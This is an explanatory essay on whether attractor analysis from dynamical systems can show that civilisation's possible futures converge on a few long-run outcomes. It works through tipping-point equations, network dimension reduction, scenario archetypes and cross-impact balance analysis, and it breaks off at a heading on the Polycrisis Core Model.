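# Attractor analysis of possible futures: do a few governing variables lead to a few long-run outcomes?

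## What does it mean to say that the future has attractors?

Attractor analysis is a method for studying where a changing system ends up. The analyst describes the system by a few quantities, writes a rule for how they change, and checks whether many different starting points lead to the same few lasting conditions. The method comes from dynamical systems, a branch of mathematics, and ecologists, economists and climate scientists have long used it. Some researchers now apply it to the human world as a whole. The Polycrisis Core Model, for instance, uses expert judgement to reduce about four million possible futures to ten.

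A system's state is its condition at one moment, as described by a chosen set of variables. If the variables are population and food supply, two numbers give the state, and a point on a graph can represent it. The graph represents the state space, the set of all states the system could be in, with one dimension for each variable. As the state changes over time, the point traces a path called the system's trajectory. An attractor is a state, or a repeating set of states, that the system approaches from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances. An attractor's basin is the set of all starting points from which the system ends at that attractor.

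The word basin comes from geography, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors*, a 1998 encyclopedia entry, uses the same comparison. Rain that falls on one side of a ridge runs down to one lake, and rain on the other side runs to another. The lakes are the attractors, and the land that drains into each is its basin. The ridge is the basin boundary, which separates starting points that lead to different attractors. A gust of wind can change which lake a raindrop ends up in only if the drop is close to the ridge.

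A governing variable is one of the few quantities whose present values, together with the rule of change, are enough to predict where the system is heading. A control parameter is a quantity that is set from outside the system or changes slowly, and its value affects which attractors exist. In a lake that can be either clear or murky, the amount of algae might be the governing variable and the yearly inflow of fertiliser the control parameter.

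### One equation in full

A single equation with one variable, x, and one control parameter, h, is enough to show all of these things at work:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

The left-hand side is the rate at which x changes. x rises where the right-hand side is positive, falls where it is negative, and stays constant where it is zero. *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (2021) gives this equation, with r in place of h, as the usual model of a system that can tip from one condition into another.

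When h = 0, the right-hand side is x − x³, which is zero at −1, 0 and +1. At x = 0.5 it equals 0.375, so x rises. At x = 1.5 it equals −1.875, so x falls. Every positive starting point therefore leads to +1 and, by the same arithmetic with the signs reversed, every negative one leads to −1. These two values are the attractors. Zero, the basin boundary, is also a resting point, but only for a system that starts exactly there, since the smallest disturbance sends x towards one attractor or the other.

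Starting near the boundary also slows the approach to an attractor. Solving the equation shows that x needs about 1.3 units of time to climb from 0.5 to 0.9, but about 5.3 units to climb from 0.01 to 0.9. It spends most of that longer climb close to zero, where it changes very slowly.

Raising h lifts the whole graph of x − x³ + h. When h = 0, the curve dips below the horizontal axis to the left of zero. The bottom of the dip is at x = −0.577, where the curve is √(4/27), or about 0.385, below the axis. As long as h is smaller than that depth, the curve still crosses the axis three times and both attractors exist. Once h is larger, the whole dip is above the axis and the lower attractor is gone.

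| h | Lower attractor | Basin boundary | Upper attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 1.09 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 1.15 |
| 0.40 | none | none | 1.16 |

A system at the lower attractor moves little as h rises from 0 to 0.38. The boundary moves more, and towards the system, so a disturbance too small to matter at h = 0 would push x across the boundary at h = 0.38. When h passes 0.385, the attractor and the boundary meet and disappear, and x rises to about 1.16.

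Setting h back to 0 does not reverse the jump. The lower attractor exists again, but x is now in the basin of the upper one and settles at +1. It returns to the lower attractor only if h falls below −0.385. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza (2014), in *Coupled catastrophes*, call the two thresholds "break" and "sustain". The parameter must pass the first to start the jump, and x then stays in the upper state until the parameter falls to the second. Someone who knows only that h = 0 today therefore cannot tell whether x is at −1 or +1 without knowing its history or measuring it.

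The same equation appears in very different fields. Brummitt and colleagues list published models that share its pattern of one or three resting points. In these models, x is economic output (for boom and bust), the value of a currency (for currency crises), well-being (for poverty traps) or the number of protesters (for uprisings). *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020) applies the equation to climate tipping elements, parts of the climate system that can shift abruptly. There the outside push, h, represents global warming, scaled so that h reaches 0.385 when warming reaches the element's critical temperature.

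The general pattern of two attractors, a boundary between them, a jump and a delayed return carries over from field to field. Researchers cannot carry over the numbers, so they can infer nothing about a real economy from the figure 0.385, and before using the equation at all they need reason to think that the economy has two resting conditions. They also choose what to treat as a variable and what to treat as a parameter. Brummitt and colleagues assume that the parameters change far more slowly than x. If h responded to x at a similar speed, it would be a second variable and the state space would need a second dimension.

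That second dimension matters because one variable that follows a fixed rule of this kind can only rise towards a resting point, fall towards one, or run off without limit. With two variables, an attractor can be a cycle. A clock's pendulum, started from various positions, settles into the same swing, and that swing is the attractor. With three or more, an attractor can also be chaotic. Exploratorium's *Chaotic Attractor* explains that a system on a chaotic attractor returns to the same set of states after a disturbance. But states that start close together on the attractor separate exponentially fast, so an analyst could know the range of conditions a system will stay within and still be unable to forecast its condition at a given date. If civilisation has attractors, they may be cycles or chaotic attractors rather than resting points.

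### Sorting, lasting and attracting

Someone who says that the future has only a few attractors may mean that futures can be sorted into a few types, that a few conditions would last if the world ever reached them, or that most trajectories lead to those conditions. Only the third claim is about basins, and it can be false even if the other two are true.

Sorting forecasts into groups is the approach with the longest record in futures studies. In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, Dator (2009) recounts looking for the one true forecast and giving up when he met too many incompatible ones, each of which made sense on its own premises. He instead collected forecasts from corporate plans, politicians' statements, science fiction, opinion polls, the last chapters of books and his own students. He found that nearly all of them fell into four groups: continued growth, collapse, discipline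 (a society that reorganises itself around survival or some fundamental value) and transformation by technology.

Dator writes that futures studies examines "images of the future" rather than the future itself, and the piles contain such images. He also asserts that all four types are equally probable in the long run, but the sorting doesn't support this. It contains no rule for how a world of one type becomes a world of another, and the sizes of the piles don't support the claim either, since he says continued growth is by far the most common image. It is also hard to read the four piles as four basins, because Dator insists that his types differ in their basic picture of how the world works and are not variations on one set of variables. Without shared variables, there is no common state space in which to draw boundaries between the basins.

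Three years later, Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues (2012) carried out a larger exercise. In *Scenario Archetypes*, they identified more than 450 scenarios published between 1997 and 2011 and matched over 160 of them to a scheme first proposed in 1997 by the Global Scenario Group, an international team of researchers. The scheme has three types of world, each with two variants. "Conventional worlds" rely either on markets or on strong government policy. In "great transitions", values change and produce either a new global order or a patchwork of self-reliant communities. "Barbarization" leads either to a fortress world, where elites in protected enclaves rule over a poor majority, or to breakdown. Hunt and colleagues find it reassuring that so many scenarios by so many authors fit the scheme.

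This result is reassuring only to the extent that the scenarios were independent, and many were not. The African Environment Outlook built its scenarios from four of the Group's narratives, and members of the Group worked on the United Nations' Global Environment Outlook. Other teams started from the same list of driving forces. Many British studies picked two uncertainties and crossed them, which yields four futures whatever the world is like. Hunt and colleagues also began with the six categories and looked for resemblances in the narratives, so they had the number six before they sorted any scenarios. They placed several scenarios in two categories at once.

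Shared ancestry cannot be the whole explanation. Hunt and colleagues also discuss an earlier review, by Morita and others, of 124 scenarios from 1980 to 1999. Dozens of these were older than the Group's work, and three of the four families that Morita's team found match the Group's worlds closely. The fourth, a high-technology future, has no counterpart. So people were imagining these types of future before the Group named them. But this is still a finding about what people imagine, and Hunt and colleagues give some of the reasons for it. Practitioners regard four scenarios as about the most an audience can take in. Hunt and colleagues suggest that the popular ones may work so well because audiences draw on places they have seen or heard of, and a scenario gains credibility "because people can imagine living there". Only three scenarios in the collection match breakdown, partly, they think,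 because it is the world people least want to think possible. That reluctance is not evidence that few trajectories lead to breakdown.

In the narratives, some types of future can turn into others. The fortress world may fall to an uprising and turn into breakdown. Breakdown may last for many decades before a recovery, from which the self-reliant communities could grow. These remarks are the beginnings of a rule for how one type changes into another, and under such a rule some of the six would be temporary stages.

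Whether an outcome lasts is a separate question from whether it is one of a few types. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) defines a persistent state as a set of conditions that the world, once in them, is expected to stay in for an extremely long time. The paper's 2019 version called almost the same thing an "attractor state". "Persistent state" fits the definition better, because the definition concerns only what happens after the world enters the state. Human extinction, for example, would last whether nearly every trajectory led to it or hardly any did.

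Mathematicians also distinguish between states that last and states that attract. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, found no agreement on the most useful definition and proposed one that requires a positive chance that a starting point chosen at random will be drawn in. In one of his examples, a resting point is surrounded by ever smaller rings that close in on it, and nothing on the rings moves. Between the rings, points drift slightly outwards. A system that starts near the centre stays near it forever because it cannot cross the next ring, but the centre draws nothing in. In another example, one place on a circle attracts the system from every starting point but does not hold it, because a small push forwards from there sends the system all the way round before it comes back. Milnor notes that most authors also require some form of stability, which is why the usual idea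 of an attractor includes a return after small disturbances.

### What the claim about basins requires

To show that most trajectories lead to a few conditions, an analyst has to supply four things. The first is a list of variables, which determines what counts as a distinct state, since two worlds that differ only in something off the list count as the same one. The second is a rule of change, which specifies where each state leads. Most collections of scenarios lack such a rule, and adding more scenarios doesn't supply one.

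The analyst must also specify a set of starting points, because "most" has no meaning without one. Even for the equation above with h = 0, the fraction of starting points that lead to +1, called the attractor's basin share, depends on the set chosen. It is a half if the points are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and three quarters if they are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The choice is harder for the real world, which has only one present condition. The set might represent uncertainty about that condition or all the conditions a world could conceivably have been in, and these two sets need not give similar shares.

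Finally, the time span matters. Suppose that x is resting at −1 when h jumps from 0 to 0.4. The lower attractor no longer exists, but x takes about 17 units of time to reach 0, because its speed drops to roughly 0.015 as it passes the spot where the attractor vanished. Between the fifth unit and the twelfth, it moves only about 0.12. An observer who watched only during those seven units could easily think the system had settled, although it was still moving toward 1.16.

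## When can a few variables stand in for a whole system?

A list of variables short enough to calculate with leaves out nearly everything about a civilisation. The omissions don't matter if the listed variables determine the others, or if the others don't affect where the system goes. The main argument for using such a list is that some variables adjust much faster than others. The fast ones settle at values that depend on the slow ones, so an analyst who knows the slow ones can work out the rest.

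### Fast variables that follow slow ones

Two equations are enough to show this:

dx/dt = x(1 − y)

dy/dt = (x² − y)/ε

Here x could be the size of a population and y the pollution it causes, which slows its growth. The value of y moves towards x² in roughly ε (epsilon) units of time. If ε is 0.01 and the system starts at x = 0.5 and y = 0.9, then within 0.05 units of time y falls to about 0.27, while x rises only to about 0.52. After that, y stays close to x², so the analyst can replace y with x² in the first equation. This gives dx/dt = x − x³, the equation of the previous section with h = 0. The system has dropped onto a curve, very nearly y = x², that mathematicians call a slow manifold.

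The replacement gets worse as ε grows. Near the attractor at x = 1, y = 1, small deviations change in proportion to e^(λt), where

λ = (−1 ± √(1 − 8ε)) / 2ε

In the one-variable equation, λ is −2. In the full pair of equations, the slower of the two rates is −2.04 when ε = 0.01 and −2.76 when ε = 0.1, so the reduced equation is quite inaccurate at the larger value. When ε is above 1/8, the number under the square root is negative and the system spirals into the attractor.

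With ε = 1 and a start at x = 0.5, y = 0.25, x climbs past 1 to about 1.24, then drops to about 0.93 before it begins to settle. An equation in x alone can't produce this path, because it gives only one rate of change for each value of x, and here x passes 1 once while rising and again while falling. The same reasoning gives a test for any proposed set of governing variables. If those variables take the same values on two occasions and the system then moves in different directions, either something outside has disturbed it or a variable is missing.

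Even at ε = 1, the reduced equation predicts the correct long-run outcome. x cannot cross zero, because its rate of change is zero there, and every positive starting point still leads to x = 1. In other systems, leaving out a variable can change the predicted outcome. A ball that rolls between two valleys in thick oil can also follow dx/dt = x − x³, because friction removes its momentum almost at once. In air, the ball keeps its momentum, so velocity becomes a second variable. A hard enough initial push can then carry the ball from the right-hand valley to the left-hand one. An equation that contains only position would put that starting point in the wrong basin.

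The physicist Hermann Haken, in *Synergetics* (1980), turned this into a general principle for systems with many parts. His best-studied example is the laser, which emits light waves at random when it receives little energy. Above a critical supply of energy, a single ordered wave takes over, and the atoms emit in step with it. Haken calls the strength of that wave an order parameter. He says the wave "slaves" the atoms, although the atoms also produce the wave. He sees the same relation between a language and the people who learn it.

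Haken (2017), in *What Can Synergetics Contribute to Embodied Aesthetics?*, gives criteria for recognising an order parameter. It changes slowly while the parts change fast, which an observer can check by timing how each reacts to a disturbance. Changing the order parameter alters how the parts behave, but changing a few parts has practically no effect on it. For example, an audience clapping in rhythm will keep its rhythm if three people stop.

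Many sociologists object to the word "slaving" because people are free to decide, and Haken replies that the hold over the parts can be stronger or weaker. Freedom alone is not much of an obstacle, since the rhythm can last even though every listener is free to stop. Haken's 1980 point that a small group can swing a society torn between two equally good options is more awkward for the criteria, because a few parts then matter a great deal just when the society could settle into either attractor.

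The glossary of *The Role of Synergetics in Science*, an encyclopedia article, limits the slaving principle to systems close to instability. As a system nears a tipping point, one quantity recovers from disturbances more and more slowly while the others recover at their usual speed, so a gap develops between their recovery speeds. Far from a tipping point, this gap isn't guaranteed, and the analyst has to show that it exists.

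### One number for a whole network

A reduction can also rest on averaging. If a system has many parts that follow similar rules, their average may move almost as if it were a single part. Gao, Barzel and Barabási (2016), in *Universal resilience patterns in complex networks*, developed this idea for a network of N components:

dx_i/dt = F(x_i) + Σ_j A_ij G(x_i, x_j)

In an ecosystem, x_i is the abundance of species i, and F is the rate at which that abundance would change on its own. G describes how species j affects species i, and A_ij is the strength of that effect. For N species, the full description has N variables and N² strengths. Four steps reduce it to one variable and one parameter.

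1. For each component, add up the strengths of its incoming links (s_in) and of its outgoing links (s_out). The total influence on a component is its s_in times the average influence of its neighbours.
2. Replace the average over a component's own neighbours with an average over the whole network, in which each component counts in proportion to its s_out. This is accurate if well-connected components neither seek out nor avoid other well-connected ones.
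3. Replace the average of the neighbours' influences with the influence of one average neighbour.
4. Take the same weighted average of all N equations, and replace the averages of F and G with their values at the average state.

The result is a single equation,

dx_eff/dt = F(x_eff) + β_eff G(x_eff, x_eff)

with x_eff = ⟨s_out x⟩ / ⟨s_out⟩ and β_eff = ⟨s_in s_out⟩ / ⟨s_out⟩, where the angle brackets stand for an ordinary average over the components. x_eff is the weighted average state, and β_eff acts as a control parameter that condenses all N² strengths into one number.

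In a four-component star, the centre has a link of strength 1 to each of the three outer components, so the link totals are 3, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 1.5 and the average of their squares is 3, so β_eff is 3/1.5 = 2. In a four-component ring with links of the same strength, every link total is 2, so β_eff is 4/2 = 2. The star and the ring therefore have the same reduced equation.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on 14 networks of species that benefit one another, such as plants that share pollinators. They took the links from field data and simulated the equations while removing plants, removing pollinators or weakening all the links. An intact network had one attractor, with high abundance. Enough damage produced a second, with low abundance, and the system could then fall into it. In one network this happened after the loss of anywhere between 30% and 70% of the species, depending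 on the order in which they were lost. But when Gao and colleagues plotted the results against β_eff, all the networks and all the types of damage fell on one curve, and the second attractor appeared when β_eff dropped below 6.97.

They found a similar pattern for the gene networks of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. There the reduced equation is dx/dt = −x + βx²/(1 + x²). Its non-zero resting points satisfy x² − βx + 1 = 0, which has real solutions only if β is at least 2. Below that value, all gene activity stops and the cell dies. (Gao and colleagues print an exponent of 1 where this equation has 2, but their threshold requires a 2.)

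The formula for β_eff also predicts that, when links are equally strong in both directions, β_eff is larger if a few components have most of the links. One very uneven network kept its single attractor until its links had lost 97% of their strength, while an even network with the same average strength kept its single attractor only until its links had lost 66%.

All of these tests compare one set of equations with another. They used links observed in nature, but simulated the collapses. They show that the average can track the full equations, but not how well the full equations describe a real ecosystem.

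### Where the average misleads

Tu, Grilli and colleagues (2016), in *Collapse of Resilience Patterns in Generalized Lotka-Volterra Dynamics and Beyond*, showed that the conditions Gao and colleagues had given are neither sufficient nor necessary. They used a standard model of interacting species for which a formula gives the resting point exactly, and they drew the interaction strengths at random with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the strengths are independent of one another, the relative error of the reduced equation, calculated from average values, is

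σ² / (N²μ² + σ²)

The reduction therefore works if N is much larger than σ/|μ|. Some strengths can be negative, which Gao and colleagues had excluded, as long as they do not nearly cancel the positive ones. For 200 species and a σ of 20 times the mean, the error is about 1%. Reciprocity makes the error much larger, and the same calculation gives about 50% if the effects that two species have on each other have a correlation of 0.5.

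Tu and colleagues also found that the reduced equation can have a stable resting point when the full system has none. Two competitors show how this happens. Suppose that each one harms the other twice as much as it harms itself:

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁ − 2x₂)

dx₂/dt = x₂(1 − x₂ − 2x₁)

The reduction gives dx/dt = x − 3x², which has an attractor at 1/3, where the competitors coexist. In the full system, they reach that point only if they start exactly equal. If one starts even slightly ahead, it grows to 1 and the other dies out. The full system has two attractors, one for each winner. The reduced equation misses both, and its attractor at 1/3 is not an attractor of the full system.

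Kundu, Kori and Masuda (2021), in *Accuracy of a one-dimensional reduction of dynamical systems on networks*, tested the method on five models with 500 components each. They ran the models on two networks, one in which every component had eight links and a second in which a few components had far more links than the rest. The error was generally larger on the second network. It also grew with the differences between the components' states or, in the gene model, between their effects on one another.

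The reduction predicted the tipping point accurately in the models of infection and gene regulation. It misplaced the tipping point in the ecosystem model and in a network whose components each follow a cubic equation similar to x − x³ + h. In those two models, the error was small except near the tipping point, where an analyst most needs accuracy. This is compatible with the slaving principle, because the slow combination of variables that exists near a tipping point need not be the average that Gao and colleagues chose in advance.

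The star and the ring show how an average can get a threshold wrong. If an infection passes along each link at rate 1 and people recover at rate 1.9, the reduced equation, with β_eff = 2, predicts that the infection persists on both networks, with a 5% chance that any given person is infectious. It does persist on the ring, but it dies out on the star because each outer person can catch it only from the centre. Persistence depends on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies a small infection. This eigenvalue is 2 for the ring, above the recovery rate of 1.9, but 1.73 for the star, below it.

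Kundu and colleagues also tried the reduction from *Spectral dimension reduction of complex dynamical networks* (2018), which is based on this eigenvalue. Its errors were smaller than those of the original method in three of the five models and larger in the other two.

The method of Gao and colleagues does not work if the influence between two components depends on the difference between them, as when heat flows from a warm place to a cold one. An average component does not differ from itself, so the interaction drops out of the reduced equation. Influences that involve three or more components at once, such as a treaty among several states, need new equations. *Dimension Reduction of Higher-Order Dynamical Networks* (2026) develops a one-variable equation for networks with only such influences, but notes that no general account yet explains when one variable is enough. According to *Resilience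 Beyond Pairwise Networks* (2026), adding a term to the equation is not enough for a network that mixes influences between two components with influences among three.

### Models that depend on a few parameter combinations

There is also evidence of simplicity in the parameters (constants) of large models. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) reviews research on "sloppy" models, in which a few combinations of parameters, called stiff, control most of the behaviour seen in the data. The other combinations can change a great deal with little effect on that behaviour.

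One of their examples is a sum of decaying quantities. With two quantities, the sum is y = e^(−at) + e^(−bt), where a and b are the decay rates and t is time. If a and b are both 1, y is 1.213 at time 0.5. Raising both rates to 1.2 lowers y to 1.098, but raising one to 1.2 and lowering the other to 0.8 barely changes it, to 1.219. Early measurements of y therefore give a good estimate of a + b but a very poor estimate of a − b.

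Transtrum and colleagues rank combinations of parameters by how strongly the model's predictions respond to each. The response typically shrinks by a roughly constant factor from one combination to the next, a pattern shared by seventeen systems biology models. *Navigating through Economic Complexity* (2024) reports the same pattern in two families of macroeconomic models. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013) argues that this hierarchy explains why physicists can describe matter with simple laws that leave out most microscopic detail.

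A model with many unknown parameters can still predict well if its predictions depend on the same stiff combinations as the data, but long-run predictions may depend on other combinations. At time 5 in the example, y is 0.0135 if both rates are 1, and more than 50% higher, at 0.0208, if they are 0.8 and 1.2. The difference between the rates matters by then because the slower decay accounts for most of what is left. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (2016) makes the general point that sloppy models have no clear cutoff between relevant and irrelevant parameters, and that a mechanism that is irrelevant under some conditions can be relevant under others. Sloppiness also depends on what researchers measure. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) notes that a systems-biology model stops being sloppy if experiments measure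 its parameters one at a time.

These findings make it more plausible that the behaviour of a large model of society depends mainly on a few combinations of parameters. They don't show that a civilisation's state space has few dimensions, because a model with two stiff parameter combinations may still need a hundred variables to describe its state.

### Summarising and governing

Researchers who have data but no equations often use principal component analysis to reduce the number of variables, as some have done with data on past societies. The method finds the weighted sum of the measured variables that varies most across cases, then the next such sum, and so on. Each sum is called a component, and researchers usually report its share of the total variance.

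A component can account for most of the variance in a dataset and still have no influence on how the system changes. Suppose a researcher records ten things about each of many societies. Nine are measures of size, such as area and population, which are perfectly correlated across societies and never change. The tenth, x, follows dx/dt = x − x³ and is unrelated to size. The researcher rescales all ten measures to the same variance, as is usual. The first component is then size, which accounts for 90% of the variance only because nine of the ten measures are about size. This component predicts nothing about what will happen, because size is fixed and has no effect on x. The remaining 10% of the variance comes from x, which determines the attractor each society reaches.

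The researcher could discover this by comparing societies with the same score on the first component. Two societies of equal size move apart if x is 0.1 in one and −0.1 in the other, so the component fails the earlier test from the spiral. Some components would pass and could be governing variables. But the test requires observations of how societies changed, which the variance share cannot replace.

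### Which conditions does a civilisation meet?

An analyst who represents a civilisation with a few variables would have to show that everything left out settles quickly, averages out or does not affect the outcome. The current values of the chosen variables would have to determine the direction of change, apart from small disturbances. The variables and the rule governing their change would also have to stay the same throughout the period studied.

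Civilisation only partly meets the condition on speed. Many prices adjust within days, while a population takes decades to age and much of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel stays in the air for centuries. A model of the next fifty years can reasonably treat prices as fast. But institutions, alliances and technologies change over years or decades, so over that period they are neither fast nor fixed. The division between fast and slow also depends on the question. Over ten thousand years, even population is a fast variable. Haken warned in 1980 that the choice of relevant features may depend on the purpose of the research. A list of variables that suits a question about famine may not suit one about war.

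Averaging looks less promising. The world has about 200 states, a few of them are far more powerful than the rest, and trade and hostility usually run in both directions. Uneven and reciprocal interactions like these increase the error in the model that Tu and colleagues studied, though that model describes species, so its numbers don't apply to states. The example of the two competitors, in which the average doesn't show which one wins, is harder to dismiss because it requires only rivals that drive each other out, as states and firms sometimes do.

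A further difficulty is that people respond to forecasts. Gao and colleagues assume that a shock changes who interacts with whom and how strongly, but not the functions F and G. A forecast can change behaviour itself. Suppose that a system follows dx/dt = x − x³ + h, and that a government dislikes both attractors and pushes back in proportion to x, so that h = −kx. The equation becomes dx/dt = (1 − k)x − x³. If k is 0.5, the attractors move from ±1 to about ±0.71. If k is above 1, they disappear, and every starting point leads to zero. If the government instead reacts gradually, with dh/dt = −0.1x, h becomes a second variable and x cycles indefinitely between positive and negative values.

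A reduction can still work with responses of this kind if they are predictable, because the analyst can write them into the rule, adding another variable if they are slow. Responses to the analysis itself are harder to include, because the rule then depends on what the analyst publishes and how many people believe it.

New technologies add variables, and nobody can list the ones that depend on knowledge no one has yet. An analyst in 1900, for example, could not have listed the number of nuclear weapons. Some new variables can safely be left out of a model because they soon settle at levels that the old variables determine. The number of refrigerators in a country, for instance, roughly follows its income. But nuclear weapons made it possible for a rich and growing population to shrink within days, which no rule fitted to the data of 1900 would have allowed. So even if a few variables describe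 the past well, they are most reliable over periods too short for another variable like this to appear, and arguments about the far future concern much longer periods.

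## How does expert judgement reduce four million futures to ten?

Much of what researchers know about the world as a whole is not written as equations. A specialist in food supply may be confident that widespread state failure would damage agriculture but unable to say how many tonnes of output would be lost. Cross-impact balance analysis turns such judgements into a list of variables and a rule for how they change. The German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published the method in 2006. *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain* (Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues, 2023) counts more than 100 studies that use it. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, the website of Weimer-Jehle's group in Stuttgart, lists energy, climate and sustainability as typical subjects. The Polycrisis Core Model applies the method to the whole human world.

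An older method, morphological analysis, starts the same way. The analyst lists the dimensions of a problem and the conditions each can take. Every combination of one condition per dimension is a possible future. *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk request for participation*, a proposal for a study of AI, has 13 dimensions and 43 conditions, which give millions of combinations. The analyst usually rules out combinations whose conditions cannot coexist, then selects a few of the rest.

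*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses morphological analysis and expert consultation to develop five scenarios, ranging from a plateau in AI capabilities to rapid self-improvement. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how few organisations control its development. The team chose them for plausibility and diversity and gave each two endings, according to *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' web version of the study. Özcan and colleagues offer the scenarios as aids to policymaking and do not predict which will happen. Like most collections of scenarios, theirs has no rule for how one state of the world leads to the next, so it has no basins of attraction. Cross-impact balance analysis adds such a rule.

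### From scores to consistent scenarios

The method divides the world into descriptors, such as energy or inequality, and gives each descriptor a short list of possible states. A scenario consists of one state for each descriptor. Experts rate how each state would affect every state of the other descriptors, using whole numbers that usually run from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).

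The scores for one state's effects on all the states of another descriptor normally sum to zero, because whatever favours one state must disfavour others. This requirement keeps the experts' judgements coherent but does not affect the results, because adding the same number to every score in such a group shifts all the totals equally, as Weimer-Jehle (2009) proves in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*.

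Homer-Dixon's slides *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (April 2026) explain the method with an invented matrix. It has three descriptors with two, two and three states, which makes 12 scenarios. Each row lists the effects of one state on the states in the columns.

| | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | 3A | 3B | 3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | | | 3 | −3 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| 1B | | | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
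| 2A | 1 | −1 | | | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2B | 0 | 0 | | | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 3A | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| 3B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| 3C | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | | | |

To test the scenario (B, A, C), the analyst adds up the rows for 1B, 2A and 3C. The totals for states A and B are 3 and −3 for descriptor 1, and 1 and −1 for descriptor 2. For descriptor 3, the totals for A, B and C are 2, −2 and 0. Descriptor 2 is consistent because it is in state A, which has its highest total. The scenario fails because descriptor 1 is in B and descriptor 3 is in C, although A has the highest total for both.

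In general, a scenario z is consistent if, for every descriptor j and every alternative state l,

Σ_i C_ij(z_i, z_j) ≥ Σ_i C_ij(z_i, l)

where C_ij(k, l) is the score for the effect of state k of descriptor i on state l of descriptor j. Only two of the 12 scenarios meet this condition. In (A, A, C), the totals are 3 and −3, 3 and −3, and 1, −3 and 2. In (B, A, A), they are −2 and 2, 1 and −1, and 2, −2 and 0.

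Few scenarios pass this test even when the matrix is filled with random numbers that favour no state. Each state of a three-state descriptor then has a one-in-three chance of the highest total. A given scenario in the example passes with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12, and because there are 12 scenarios, one passes on average. With any number of descriptors, the probability of passing is one divided by the number of scenarios, so four million scenarios with random scores would also leave about one, or a few more because ties count as passes. The drop from millions of scenarios to about ten is therefore no evidence that the world has few attractors. The experts' judgements matter because they determine which scenarios pass.

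### The succession rule decides the basins

A scenario is consistent when no descriptor has a state that scores higher than its current one. To find out where an inconsistent scenario leads, the analyst uses a succession rule, which changes the scenario step by step. The global rule moves every inconsistent descriptor to its highest-scoring state at once. The local rule moves only the descriptor whose current state scores furthest below its best. In (B, A, C), descriptor 1 is 6 points below its best state and descriptor 3 is 2 points below. The local rule therefore changes descriptor 1, which gives (A, A, C), and the succession ends there because that scenario is consistent.

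Weimer-Jehle describes two further rules. Under the incremental rule, a descriptor moves towards its best state one neighbouring state at a time. Under the adiabatic rule, the analyst ranks the descriptors from fastest to slowest and always changes the fastest inconsistent one. The table below shows where each scenario ends under three of the rules if tied descriptors stay as they are. In the adiabatic column, descriptor 1 is the fastest and descriptor 3 the slowest.

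| Start | Local | Global | Adiabatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A, A) | (B, A, A) | cycle | (B, A, A) |
| (A, A, B) | (A, A, C) | (A, A, C) | (A, A, C) |
| (A, A, C) | (A, A, C) | (A, A, C) | (A, A, C) |
| (A, B, A) | (B, A, A) | (B, A, A) | (B, A, A) |
| (A, B, B) | (A, A, C) | cycle | (A, A, C) |
| (A, B, C) | (A, A, C) | cycle | (A, A, C) |
| (B, A, A) | (B, A, A) | (B, A, A) | (B, A, A) |
| (B, A, B) | (B, A, A) | cycle | (A, A, C) |
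| (B, A, C) | (A, A, C) | cycle | (A, A, C) |
| (B, B, A) | (B, A, A) | (B, A, A) | (B, A, A) |
| (B, B, B) | (B, A, A) | (B, A, A) | (A, A, C) |
| (B, B, C) | (B, A, A) | cycle | (A, A, C) |

Under the local rule, the basin of (A, A, C) holds 5 scenarios and that of (B, A, A) holds 7. Under the global rule, they hold 2 and 4, and the other 6 scenarios end in a cycle between (B, A, C) and (A, A, A). The cycle arises because descriptors 1 and 3 each respond to the other's previous state, so both keep changing. The global counts also depend on how ties are treated. They change from 2, 4 and 6 to 2, 3 and 7 if a tied descriptor always moves to state A, and to 2, 5 and 5 if it always moves to B.

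The adiabatic rule gives (A, A, C) 8 scenarios and (B, A, A) 4, so (A, A, C), which had the smaller basin under the local rule, now has the larger one. If the ranking is 3, 1, 2, the basins contain 3 and 9 scenarios, respectively. The matrix and the two consistent scenarios are the same in every case. Weimer-Jehle notes that his rules always share the same consistent scenarios but can differ in their basins and cycles.

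Schweizer and colleagues found the same effect in a matrix built from real expert judgements about population, income and education. Each descriptor could be high, medium or low, which gives 27 scenarios. Under the global rule, 15 led to low population with high income and education, 3 to high population with medium income and education, and 8 to a cycle. High population with low income and education, a kind of poverty trap, had a basin containing only itself. Under the adiabatic rule, the cycle disappeared and the poverty trap's basin grew to 6 scenarios. Schweizer and colleagues conclude that the cycle was an artefact of changing all the descriptors at once.

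Researchers don't agree on what a succession rule represents. Weimer-Jehle justifies the local rule on the grounds that the part of a system under the most pressure reacts first. The adiabatic rule suits systems whose fast parts settle before the slow ones move, which is the idea behind Haken's slaving principle. In *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, Zhao (2023) treats the rules as styles of policy, with the global rule as a radical attempt to fix everything at once. Schweizer and colleagues write that analysts usually consider the choice of rule secondary, because they don't expect succession to represent real behaviour. This is reasonable for an analyst who only wants the consistent scenarios, but a comparison of basin sizes depends on the rule as much as on the scores.

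### The Polycrisis Core Model

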